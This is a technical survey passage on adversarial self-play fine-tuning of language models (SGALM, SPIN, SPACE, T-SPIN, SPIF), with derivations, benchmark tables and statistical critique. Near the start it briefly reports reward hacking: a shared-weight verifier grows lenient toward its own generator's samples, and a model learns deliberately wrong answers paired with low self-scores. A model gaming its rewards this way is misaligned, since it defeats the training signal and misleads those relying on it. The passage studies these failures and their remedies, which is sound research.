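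The original GAN objective gives two updates. The discriminator update treats the generated samples as fixed text. The generator update is a policy gradient step that lowers the average of log(1 − D) and treats each D as a fixed number.

Holding one role fixed while training the other matters because both updates change the same weights. Otherwise the model could also lower the discriminator's loss by writing worse fakes, and the generator's loss by answering "Real" to everything. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that answer a question and then score their own answer. When the rewards for a good answer and an accurate score were added together, the model learned to give an obviously wrong answer and a very low score. The remedy was to apply each reward only to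 the tokens it concerned.

SGALM separates the gradients in a similar way, but each update still changes weights that the other role uses. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that a verifier that shares weights with a generator can become more lenient towards that generator's samples, so rewards rise without the answers improving. It counters this by training the verifier on examples with known verdicts as well as on current outputs. SGALM has a comparable safeguard, because every round trains the discriminator on real samples labelled real and newly generated samples labelled fake. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also puts both roles in one model, to save memory and help generalisation, but its critic compares two answers instead of judging one.

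### Results on three benchmarks

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, separately on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MBPP. ARC-Challenge has about 1,120 multiple-choice science questions for training, and MBPP has about 120 short Python programming tasks. Each GSM8K round took 1.5 hours on four A100 GPUs.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Self-Instruct uses SFT to train the model on problems and answers that the untrained model wrote. In Self-Rewarding, the model grades its own answers and trains on the resulting preferences. SPIN is a form of self-play that always labels the real answer as preferred over the model's own.

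| Method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.95 | 48.04 | 72.37 |
| SFT | 68.61 | 51.39 | 71.60 |
| Self-Instruct | 68.40 | 51.65 | 71.98 |
| Self-Rewarding | 68.83 | 48.01 | 73.15 |
| SPIN | 69.29 | 48.85 | 71.21 |
| SGALM, discriminator update only | 69.83 | 49.24 | 73.15 |
| SGALM, generator update only | 70.58 | 52.58 | 73.54 |
| SGALM with two separate models | 72.65 | 51.65 | 76.26 |
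| SGALM | 72.71 | 53.02 | 75.10 |

SGALM beats every outside method on all three datasets. These methods include two more self-play baselines, the better of which scored 69.77 on GSM8K. If the scores vary a lot by chance, these results are weaker evidence that SGALM is better.

A benchmark score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the standard error of an accuracy p on N questions as √(p(1 − p)/N). For SGALM's 72.71 per cent on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, this is 1.23 points, the same as the error bar Wu and colleagues report. Their other GSM8K error bars are also close to the formula's values, and their ARC-Challenge error bars are about what it gives for 1,200 questions.

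The MBPP error bars are too small. Every MBPP score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 257, so the test set probably had that size. On 257 problems, the standard error is about 2.7 points, but the reported values range from 1.10 to 1.95. SGALM solved 193 problems, compared with 186 for the starting model.

Combining two models' standard errors as √(a² + b²), which assumes their errors are independent, overstates the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Wang found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as the standard error of a single score. The next table shows each of SGALM's gains divided by each of these two estimates. Values above 1.96 pass the usual 5 per cent threshold.

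| Comparison | Gain in points | Gain / independent error | Gain / approximate paired error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, over starting model | 4.76 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| GSM8K, over SFT | 4.10 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, over starting model | 4.98 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, over SFT | 1.63 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| MBPP, over starting model | 2.73 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| MBPP, over SFT | 3.50 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the gain on GSM8K. On ARC-Challenge, SGALM did better than the starting model but not clearly better than SFT. The gain on MBPP could easily be due to chance.

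These ratios leave out variation between training runs, since the formula covers only the sampling of questions. A second run of SGALM with a different random seed could end higher or lower, and the error bars don't show by how much. Such variation can be large. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one checkpoint of the OLMo-2 model 16 times on stored answers with random rewards. The checkpoint started at 13.5 per cent on synthetic arithmetic problems and gained 4.5 points on average, but the best run ended at 80.0 per cent. This is an extreme case, since random rewards probably make training more erratic than a discriminator does. Wu and colleagues also picked the best of three learning rates for each method, which would inflate the scores if they used the test questions to choose.

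### Was the reward responsible?

Random rewards raise a second doubt, because they can improve a model without carrying any information about its answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the best-known case, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. In the same work, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, though Mao and colleagues later found large gains in some OLMo-2 checkpoints. They suggest that such training draws out abilities the model already has but doesn't fully use. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real test problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 per cent.

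SGALM starts from a Qwen2.5 model, so its improvement alone doesn't show that the discriminator's scores were informative. Training it with the same scores shuffled among the samples would test this, but Wu and colleagues report no such control.

The starting score on GSM8K is also low. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 86.7 per cent for the same model, 14 points above its score after SGALM training. The two evaluations presumably differ in their prompts, in how the answer is extracted from the text, or both. On MBPP, where SGALM's gain was smallest, the developers' score of 72.7 nearly matches the starting score of 72.37. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in a group of popular reinforcement-learning papers, where the starting models' scores were well below the official ones, which left the real improvement unclear.

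When a model starts with a low score, a change in answer format can look like an improvement. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) scored the same 500 ARC-Challenge outputs in two ways, comparing two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one of which had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The gain was 30.6 points when the scoring program read only answers in a formatted box, but 9.8 points when it could also read answers stated in ordinary sentences.

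SGALM might benefit in the same way if the GSM8K scoring extracts the answer after the four hash marks. But SFT trains on this exact format and gained only 0.66 points, so format alone probably doesn't explain SGALM's lead over SFT. This isn't conclusive, because SFT also trains the model to copy the short human solutions, which may have lowered its accuracy.

### What each update contributes

The version with only the discriminator update is never rewarded for the text it generates, yet it gained 1.9 points on GSM8K, 1.2 on ARC-Challenge and 0.8 on MBPP. Wu and colleagues take these gains as evidence that learning to discriminate also improves a model's understanding of the subject, but none of the three is large compared with its sampling error. The update also changed the model's writing, with the KL divergence between the generator's distributions in successive rounds adding up to 5.89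 over four rounds, compared with 11.92 for full SGALM.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of a link between judging and generating. They trained Qwen2.5 models only to judge whether their own maths answers were correct. The 3-billion-parameter model then averaged 29.5 per cent over six maths benchmarks, against 28.5 per cent after ordinary training on generating answers, and wrote about 40 per cent fewer tokens. Training only on generating answers didn't reliably improve judging. After that training, the same model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions fell from 59.8 to 55.2 per cent.

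The labels in that experiment came from checking each answer against a reference, so the model had to learn something about mathematics to judge well. A real-or-fake discriminator can succeed by recognising style, so the result may not carry over to SGALM.

The version with only the generator update skips discriminator training, so its reward depends on the model's existing sense of "Real" and "Fake". The scores still drift as the weights change. This version achieved 4.54 of the 4.98 points that full SGALM gained on ARC-Challenge, 2.63 of the 4.76 on GSM8K, and three of the seven extra MBPP problems. Training the discriminator therefore added only 0.44 points on ARC-Challenge. It added 2.13 on GSM8K, which is suggestive but less than two standard errors even by the paired estimate. The generator-only version also used real samples, since every generation prompt included four of them.

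With two separate models, the method scored slightly lower on GSM8K and 1.37 points lower on ARC-Challenge, but solved three more problems on MBPP. Wu and colleagues infer that one model benefits from combining the roles on easier tasks but lacks the capacity for both on harder ones, such as MBPP. This explanation is doubtful, because the starting model solved 72 per cent of MBPP and only 48 per cent of ARC-Challenge, and all three differences are within sampling error. In practical terms, one model did about as well as two with roughly half the training compute.

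### Far from equilibrium

Before training, the discriminator scored nearly everything high, averaging 0.992 for real GSM8K samples and 0.985 for generated ones. After one round, real samples averaged above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2. The convergence proof describes a state where both averages are 0.5.

Later rounds didn't close the gap. Wu and colleagues sampled 320 generated problems after the fourth round, and the average D was 0.07, compared with 0.94 for real problems. On an even mix, a discriminator that answered "Real" with probability D would be right about 94 per cent of the time. At equilibrium, it would be right 50 per cent of the time. Training never came near the state the proof describes, so the proof can't explain SGALM's benchmark gains.

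Designers of image GANs can restore the balance by weakening the discriminator or strengthening the generator, but Wu and colleagues point out that they can't do this when both are the same network. *Self-Consistent Learning* (2023) instead trains a generator and a discriminator to cooperate rather than compete, until their scores agree. However, the improvement it reports is in the discriminator's ability to recognise sentences with matching meanings.

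It is unclear what distinguishes the generated problems from real ones. Wu and colleagues say they found no obvious pattern, but the few examples they print suggest a possible formatting cue. In the real samples, the solution starts with "A:" on the line after the problem. Both printed problems from the fourth-round model instead have a blank line there, followed directly by "Let's think step by step." Of the two printed problems from the untrained model, one also omits "A:" and the other has it after a blank line. A discriminator could use these differences without considering the mathematics.

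Four cases are too few to show how common this pattern is, and the discriminator must also be using something else. A problem about rows of tulips lacked the "A:" and still scored 0.906, the highest of the 320. The lowest, at about 0.000005, also lacked it. That problem asked how to change the proportions of three kinds of widget, and its solution ended in the impossible equation 0 = 12960. Some real samples scored very low despite having the label, including a correct solution about the price of a painting, which scored 0.0019.

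If the generator never writes "A:", the policy gradient can't train it to, because the update only changes how likely the model is to repeat what it has sampled. Such a formatting difference could therefore persist for many rounds, even if a person could easily fix it.

### How standardised rewards still give a signal

As in the early text GANs, log(1 − D) hardly varies among samples that the discriminator rejects. The median score after four rounds was 0.018, for which log(1 − D) is −0.018. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policy gradient updates can vanish when the rewards lie very close to their average. Wu and colleagues deal with this by standardising the rewards within each batch of generated samples:

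Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), with rᵢ = −log(1 − D(zᵢ))

Take a batch of four samples, all of which the discriminator considers fake:

| D | Reward r | Standardised reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −0.77 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | −0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.051 | −0.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.223 | +1.70 |

The update makes the last sample more likely and the others less likely. If every D were ten times smaller, the standardised rewards would change by less than 0.03. The generator therefore learns which of its samples look least fake, even when they all look fake. A flaw that all the samples share, such as a missing "A:", lowers every score, and subtracting the mean cancels most of that effect. Training can continue despite the flaw, but the update does little to correct it.

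The method works only if the discriminator ranks the generated samples sensibly. Wu and colleagues show that the scores of generated samples are spread out, but part of that spread could be noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) illustrates how standardising exaggerates small differences. Rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 produce the same standardised values as 0, 0.5 and 1, although the differences in quality are much smaller. In its experiments, a model improved faster when the rewards were only centred on the mean and multiplied by a constant than when they were standardised.

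The set of samples used for the mean also matters. *Part I* (2025) distinguishes standardising over several answers to one prompt from standardising over a whole batch, as SGALM does. In small batches, the mean and standard deviation are noisy. *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's reasoning model, compared both approaches against no standardisation and found no significant difference in performance. The choice probably matters more for SGALM because its raw rewards are close to zero.

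Standardisation also causes a problem near equilibrium. In the earlier two-output example, the plain policy gradient with D as the reward is 0.052 when the generator produces A half the time. It falls to 0.0025 at 69 per cent, just below the target of 70, so the generator slows down as it gets close. With standardised rewards, the gradient is 0.50 at 50 per cent and 0.46 at 69 per cent, so the generator would overshoot the target and keep oscillating unless the learning rate fell. SGALM's scores are so far from 0.5 that this hasn't yet mattered in practice.

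### The theorem about prompts without examples

SGALM trains the generator with four examples in the prompt, but users normally ask a question without giving any. Wu and colleagues offer a theorem to connect the two situations. They treat a language model as if it chooses between "domains", each of which is a distribution over texts. Given some examples, the model multiplies each domain's prior probability by the probability of the examples under that domain, then generates text from the domain with the largest product.

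Suppose training has fully succeeded, so that the model writes perfect target text whenever it sees target examples. According to the proof, every other domain must then have a prior of zero. If another domain kept some prior probability, some target example would be so much more typical of that domain that the model would pick that domain by mistake. Its output would then differ from the target, which contradicts the assumption. With only the target domain left, the model must also write target text when it sees no examples.

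Read literally, this means a model trained on GSM8K could produce only GSM8K problems. It could no longer write a letter or a Python program, even though Wu and colleagues assume that training preserves the model's general ability to learn from examples. The model also couldn't act as the discriminator, which has to answer "Real" or "Fake" to a prompt that isn't a GSM8K problem.

The proof wrongly assumes that a confusing example always exists. Suppose the model starts with a prior of 0.6 for Python programs and 0.4 for word problems. A word problem has practically no chance of appearing among Python programs, so four word problems in the prompt always lead the model to the right domain. The generator can then match the target perfectly while the prior for Python stays at 0.6. Without a prompt, this model would write Python, so the theorem fails for domains that are easy to tell apart.

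This failure is encouraging for the method because it means that learning one domain needn't erase the others. It also suggests a simpler reason why training with examples helps even when the model is later used without them. A word problem already identifies its domain, so it can replace the four examples. Whether SGALM damages other abilities in practice is unknown, since Wu and colleagues tested each model only on the kind of task it had trained on.

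### Memorisation and mode collapse

Wu and colleagues checked whether the discriminator had memorised the training samples by comparing its scores for GSM8K training problems with its scores for test problems it hadn't seen during SGALM training. The two distributions were very similar, so the discriminator must have learned a pattern that applies to new real problems.

The pattern might still be superficial, because the test problems have the same "A:" and bracket notation as the training problems. The model could also have met both sets during pre-training. Qwen's developers removed training text that overlapped heavily with test data, but such filters aren't perfect. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from their first 60 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison also doesn't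 show whether the generator copies training problems, because it only concerns the discriminator.

On mode collapse, Wu and colleagues report that they never saw two identical generated samples. After four rounds, 28 per cent of the generated problems began with "A bakery", 10 per cent with "A bakery makes" and 1.25 per cent with "A bakery makes cupcakes". They think the model has recognised the type of problem and then varies the details. They add that the untrained model showed a similar pattern.

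Identical samples would be an extreme form of mode collapse, so their absence is only weak evidence against collapse. A generator can collapse onto one topic without repeating itself word for word, as with Bou and colleagues' oyster abstracts. A better test would compare the topics of the generated problems with those of the real ones. It seems very unlikely that 28 per cent of the real problems are about bakeries, but Wu and colleagues don't report the share for either the real problems or the untrained model, so it is unclear whether SGALM narrowed the range of problems or the original model's range was already narrow.

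### Using the generated problems to train another model

Wu and colleagues also used the trained model to generate data for a smaller one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used SFT to train the smaller model on the real GSM8K training set plus one, two or four times as many generated problems. SGALM generated eight times as many problems as needed, and they kept the ones with the highest D from its discriminator. After four rounds the average D was only 0.07, so the filter selects the least fake-looking problems from a set that the discriminator mostly scores as fake.

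Self-Instruct used problems from the untrained 3-billion-parameter model without a filter. A third method, RFT, kept the real questions, had the untrained model answer each one eight times, and used a solution that reached the most common answer. The table gives the GSM8K accuracy of the smaller model, which scored 50.72 per cent before training and 57.16 per cent after SFT on the real problems alone.

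| Source of the generated data | 1 × real set | 2 × real set | 4 × real set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 57.83 | 57.04 | 54.25 |
| RFT | 58.06 | 58.03 | 57.65 |
| Self-Instruct questions, RFT answers | 57.95 | 58.82 | 57.80 |
| SGALM with its filter | 58.25 | 59.56 | 59.73 |

At the largest size, SGALM's data gave a score 5.5 points higher than Self-Instruct's, a difference of 2.8 standard errors if the two scores are independent. Wu and colleagues describe the decline under Self-Instruct as model collapse, although that term usually refers to damage over repeated rounds of training on generated data. They also describe SGALM's rise from 58.25 to 59.73 as a positive scaling law, but three data points and a gain of 1.5 points, less than one standard error by the same measure, are weak evidence for one.

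Much of the protection seems to come from filtering of any kind. Choosing the most common answer, with no adversarial training, kept accuracy near 57.7 per cent at the largest size. SGALM's lead of about two points could come from its discriminator, which picks the problems, or from its generator, which writes them after several rounds of training. Applying SGALM's filter to the untrained model's problems, and leaving SGALM's own problems unfiltered, would separate the two effects.

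## Self-play fine-tuning, with a discriminator built from the model's own probabilities

SGALM gets a verdict by prompting the model to answer "Real" or "Fake". SPIN, an older method, instead computes the discriminator's score from the probabilities that the model gives to an answer. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*.

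SPIN starts from a model that has already gone through SFT and reuses the prompts and real answers from that training. In each round, the current model answers every prompt, and training then updates a copy of it to prefer the real answers to the generated ones. The current model is therefore the generator, and the updated copy is both the discriminator and the generator for the next round.

### Deriving the loss

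Let y be the real answer to a prompt, y′ the old model's answer, and f the discriminator's score. The discriminator should score y above y′, so it minimises

E[ℓ(f(y) − f(y′))], with ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t))

The loss ℓ is 0.693 when the two scores are equal and falls towards zero as the real answer's score rises further above the other. Chen and colleagues do not use the plain difference in scores as the loss because it has no lower limit, so training could push the scores apart indefinitely.

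The generator should get high scores without moving too far from the old model. It therefore maximises

E_p[f] − λ · KL(p‖p_old)

where λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

p_new(z) = p_old(z) · exp(f(z)/λ) / Z

Using this formula directly would require Z, a sum over every possible answer. The way round this is to solve for f instead:

f(z) = λ log( p_new(z) / p_old(z) ) + λ log Z

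Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Any candidate for the new model thus defines a discriminator, and the best generator against that discriminator is the candidate itself. One training step can do both jobs. Writing r(z) for the log-ratio log(p_new(z)/p_old(z)), the SPIN loss is

L = E[ℓ(λ r(y) − λ r(y′))]

If training doubles the probability of the real answer and halves the probability of the generated one, the log-ratios are +0.693 and −0.693. With λ = 1, the gap is 1.386 and the loss is 0.223. The generated answers are fixed text during a round, and the gradient flows through their probabilities, so SPIN doesn't need policy gradients or a continuous relaxation.

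This is also the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a training toolkit, implements SPIN as DPO and replaces the reference model after every round. The main difference is that in DPO a person or another model has compared the two answers, but SPIN assumes that the real one is better. DPO also fits a fixed set of preferences, so one round can be enough, whereas SPIN needs new samples as the model changes.

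### Why matching the data is a fixed point

If the old model already reproduces the distribution of real answers, any two answers are equally likely to appear as (real, generated) or the other way round. If the gap between them is u in one order, it is −u in the other, and because ℓ is convex, the average of ℓ(u) and ℓ(−u) is at least ℓ(0) = 0.693. No new model can therefore get a loss below this value, and leaving the model unchanged gives exactly this value. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the old model doesn't match the data, a model that does match has a lower loss than the old one when λ is small enough.

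They also derive where a fully optimised round ends:

p_new(z) ∝ p_old(z) · ( p_real(z) / p_old(z) )^(1/λ)

In the two-output example, where A makes up 70 per cent of the real samples and the model starts at 50 per cent, one round gives these results:

| λ | Probability of A after one round |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.542 |
| 2 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 |

At λ = 1, the model reaches the target in one round, and smaller values overshoot it. Under the formula, each round multiplies the error in the log-odds of A by 1 − 1/λ, so the error shrinks only if λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.1 the factor is −9, and a second fully optimised round would reduce the probability of A almost to zero.

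Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their training. Their models didn't swing back and forth like this, presumably because each round took a limited number of small steps and stopped well short of the minimum. The theorem is correct about the fixed point, but it doesn't explain why training was stable at 0.1.

### The 2024 experiment

The starting model was zephyr-7b-sft-full, which is Mistral-7B after SFT on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. Chen and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues and ran four rounds of self-play. The real answers came from a teacher model, since OpenAI's Turbo models generated UltraChat's text, although the paper calls them human.

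The table shows the average score over six benchmarks, along with three of the individual scores. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects.

| | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
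| Round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for nearly four fifths of the total gain, and MMLU fell slightly. The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round and by only 0.19 in the last. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value from the third round and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 in the fourth. Both changes make the updates smaller, which may explain some of the levelling off. Training for more epochs on the first round's answers didn't match the second round's results, so fresh samples helped.

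A DPO model trained from the same starting point on about 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4 averaged 61.31, which SPIN passed in its second round. Another epoch of SFT lowered the average to 57.23. Chen and colleagues conclude that SPIN can still improve a model using data on which further SFT no longer helps.

Later results make that conclusion doubtful. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports SFT on the full dialogue set from the same Zephyr model, which raised the GSM8K score from 25.85 to 42.25. In the 2024 experiment, the extra epoch of SFT left the score at 25.85, and SPIN's highest score was 38.97. The two SFT runs must have differed in their settings, and the weaker one made SPIN look better. In the SGALM comparison, which started from a stronger model, SPIN gained only 1.3 points on GSM8K.

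### When the loss depends only on a gap

SPIN's loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, not on their individual values. Suppose the log-ratio is −1 for the real answer, which has therefore lost 63 per cent of its probability, and −3 for the generated one. The difference is 2, and with λ = 1 the loss is 0.127. Log-ratios of −5 and −7 give the same loss, although the real answer has then lost 99.3 per cent of its probability.

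The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. With unlimited samples, those answers would turn up in other pairs, and training would correct their probabilities. In practice, each prompt has one real answer and one or two generated ones, out of an almost endless number of possible answers. The two answers in a pair also tend to share many words, so lowering the probability of one likely lowers the other's too.

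*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this decline during the first round of SPIN. The log-ratios of the real answers fell, meaning that the model was becoming less likely to write the answers it was supposed to learn. The gap still widened because the log-ratios of the generated answers fell faster.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs*, published in January 2026 by a team with the same lead author, measured the probabilities directly. The real answers had higher log-probabilities than the generated ones in the first round of SPIN, but lower ones in the second and third. In nearly half of the second round's samples, the log-ratio and the log-probability ranked the two answers in opposite orders, so the answer with the higher training score was not necessarily the one the model was more likely to write.

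This reversal is weaker evidence of a fault than the falling log-ratios. A model samples answers to which it assigns high probability, so its own text will often have a higher probability than text from another source. At equilibrium, real and generated answers have the same average log-probability, so the distributions would also differ if the real answers kept a higher average.

Both papers also give a second explanation for SPIN's instability, but it holds only for single pairs of identical answers. If a generated answer is identical to the real one, the gap is zero whatever the model does, so the loss is constant and every model is optimal. But real and generated answers can still differ within a pair when their distributions match. Suppose the old model gives A its correct probability of 0.7 and a new model moves to 0.9. With λ = 1, the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.782, because some pairs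 still have A as the real answer and B as the generated one, and others have the reverse. The loss therefore still has a unique minimum at the real distribution, as the original SPIN proof implies. The falling log-ratios explain the instability better, without assuming identical answers.

### Fixing absolute values with SPACE

One early response, *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024), changed the opponent by drawing the generated answers from a mixture of earlier models instead of only the latest one. SPACE keeps the latest model as the opponent and changes the loss.

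It uses noise-contrastive estimation, which learns an unknown distribution by learning to distinguish its samples from those of a known "noise" distribution. Here the noise is the old model, whose probabilities are easy to compute. With μ generated answers for every real one, the new model defines the probability that an answer is real as

D(z) = p_new(z) / ( p_new(z) + μ · p_old(z) )

SPACE then applies the ordinary GAN discriminator loss:

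L = −E_real[log D(y)] − μ · E_old[log(1 − D(y′))]

For μ = 1, D is Goodfellow and colleagues' optimal discriminator with p_new in place of p_real. It is therefore optimal exactly when the new model matches the real distribution, whatever the old model was. Real and generated answers now have separate terms, so a fall in both log-ratios no longer cancels out:

| Log-ratio of real answer | Log-ratio of generated answer | SPIN loss | SPACE loss |
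|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0.127 | 0.627 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.127 | 1.362 |
| −5 | −7 | 0.127 | 5.008 |

The real answers' log-ratios rose during the first round of SPACE and stayed near zero in later rounds, while those of the generated answers fell. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that once a model reaches the real distribution, it stays there. SPIN also has this property, although they present it as an advantage of SPACE. Their measurements do support another advantage over SPIN, that SPACE stops the real answers from losing probability.

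### Adding the initial model's samples with T-SPIN

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* proposes T-SPIN, which makes two changes to SPIN. It adds a third answer, y₀, which the initial model wrote before any self-play, and it drops the old model's probabilities from the score:

L = E[ ℓ(α log p_new(y) − α log p_new(y′)) + β · ℓ(α log p_new(y′) − α log p_new(y₀)) ]

The first term favours the real answer over the latest generated one, and the second favours the latest generated answer over the initial model's. The weight β is 0 in the first round, when both generated answers come from the same model, and 0.1 afterwards. The second term is included because the initial model's answers should remain clearly worse even when the latest ones become hard to distinguish from real text. Zhou and colleagues gave their critic a similar signal by pairing samples from late and early pretraining.

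Wang and colleagues replace the generator's KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which removes the old model from the score. The best generator's probabilities are then proportional to exp(f(z)/α), so the score f(z) is α log p_new(z), and a higher score now always means a higher probability. In every round they tracked, the real answers kept higher log-probabilities than the generated ones.

T-SPIN's new loss still depends only on differences between log-probabilities. Log-probabilities of −100 and −102 give the same loss as −200 and −202, so T-SPIN controls which answer is more probable but doesn't prevent both from becoming less probable.

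Dropping the old model also means that the real distribution is no longer a fixed point. In the two-output example, with α = 1, the first round takes the probability of A from 0.5 to the correct 0.7. In the second round, real and generated answers have the same distribution, so A beats B as often as B beats A. Without the old model's probabilities in the score, the first term is lowest when A and B are equally likely. The second term pushes the probability of A above 0.5, but its weight is only 0.1, so a fully optimised round ends at 0.52. T-SPIN's benefits in practice must therefore come from something other than convergence to the real distribution, and they may depend on stopping each round early.

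### Results of the two remedies

Both teams trained Mistral-7B and the Zephyr model for five rounds on 50,000 UltraChat prompts. The table shows averages over ten benchmarks, but the two papers used different sets of ten, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Experiment | Start | SPIN, best round | SPIN, last round | New method, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 49.33 | 48.57 | 52.43 |
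| SPACE, Zephyr | 44.88 | 48.25 | 47.26 | 49.00 |
| T-SPIN, Mistral-7B | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.32 | 45.02 |
| T-SPIN, Zephyr | 38.56 | 41.14 | 40.62 | 43.47 |

SPIN declined after its best round in all four experiments, but by less than one point. SPACE and T-SPIN kept improving on average. They beat SPIN's best round by between 0.75 points, for SPACE on Zephyr, and 3.1 points, on Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's GSM8K score rose from 37.68 to 46.02 with SPACE and to 45.92 with T-SPIN.

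A few benchmarks drive these averages. GSM8K and IFEval account for almost nine tenths of T-SPIN's gain on Zephyr. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum word count. Zephyr started at 2.76 on it, far below the 23.63 of its base model, Mistral-7B. A fine-tuned chat model should not be so much worse than its base model at following instructions, so the low score may come from a mismatch between Zephyr's usual prompt format and the test's. In that case, some of the gain came from learning the format.

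IFEval also varies a lot between runs. After five rounds of SPIN, Zephyr scored 11.75 on it in the SPACE paper and 22.88 in the T-SPIN paper, although the two papers describe nearly the same set-up. That difference alone shifts a ten-benchmark average by 1.1 points, which is more than SPACE's lead on Zephyr. SPACE's gains on Mistral-7B are more convincing.

The SPACE ablation varied the number of generated answers for each real one. After one round on Mistral-7B, the average score was 50.18 with one generated answer, 51.25 with three and 51.06 with seven. By the third round, the three versions were within 0.1 points of one another. Each round took about 4 hours with one generated answer, 11 with three and 18 with seven.

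Removing the initial model's samples from T-SPIN lowered its final average on Zephyr from 43.47 to 41.79. It also made the GSM8K score fall six points in the second round before recovering, a drop the full method did not have. A version that kept these samples but put the old model's probabilities back into the score did worse than T-SPIN in every round. Including the initial model's samples and leaving the old model's probabilities out of the score therefore both seem to help, although the second change has the weaker theoretical justification.

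Both papers also report that self-play on a quarter of the data gives a higher average score than SFT on all of it. In the T-SPIN experiments on Zephyr, two rounds of self-play on 50,000 real answers averaged 42.56, compared with 40.65 for SFT on the same number and 42.01 for SFT on all 200,000. Self-play seems to use scarce data more efficiently, but its advantage over SFT on the full set is only about half a point.

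### SPIN as adversarial imitation learning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, place SPIN in the same family as GAIL. They treat the source of the real answers as an expert policy π* and the language model as a learner π. A reward function r̂ tries to separate the two:

max_r̂ min_π E[ σ( E_π*[r̂] − E_π[r̂] ) − ψ(r̂) ]

σ is an increasing function, and ψ is a penalty that limits the reward. GAIL, SPIN and several preference-based methods differ mainly in their choice of σ and ψ, which determines which distance between distributions training reduces. GAIL's choices give the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and SPIN's logistic loss gives a KL divergence.

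In practice, the algorithm alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the model, as GAIL does. The model's update has the same KL penalty and exact solution as in SPIN, so the two steps again reduce to one.

The guarantee concerns the duality gap, which measures how much the two players together could still gain by changing their strategies. It is zero at equilibrium. After K rounds, the gap is at most of the order of

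(D + B) · R² / √K

where R is the largest reward allowed, D bounds the KL divergence between the expert and the models considered, and B reflects the range of possible rewards. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds, so it says little about runs of three or five. It also covers the average of all the models produced during training, whereas people use the last one, and it assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly.

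This theorem doesn't cover SPIN's logistic loss. Li and colleagues prove separately that, with this loss, each fully optimised round reduces the KL divergence from the real distribution to at most 1 − 1/λ of its previous value. At λ = 2, the divergence at least halves. The proof requires λ to be at least 1, so it doesn't cover Chen and colleagues' usual setting of 0.1.

Because the bound grows with R², Li and colleagues looked for a method with limited rewards. Their variant, SPIF, replaces the logistic loss with squared errors:

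L = ½ E_real[(λ r(y) − 1/c)²] + ½ E_old[(λ r(y′) + 1/c)²] + (ζ/2) E[r²]

The first two terms pull the score of a real answer towards 1/c and that of a generated answer towards −1/c. The last term keeps the log-ratios of both kinds of answer small. Without it, the best reward for an answer z would be

(1/c) · ( p_real(z) − p_old(z) ) / ( p_real(z) + p_old(z) )

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. With their setting of c = 2, this is the optimal GAN discriminator's output minus one half. SPIF also fixes absolute values, as SPACE does, and leaves a model that matches the data unchanged.

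The last term strongly affects where the loss is lowest. With the reported λ of 0.001, a score of 1/c corresponds to a log-ratio of 500, or a change in probability by a factor of e^500. With the last term included and ζ = 0.001, the loss for a single real answer is lowest at a log-ratio of about 1, where the answer is about 2.7 times as probable as before.

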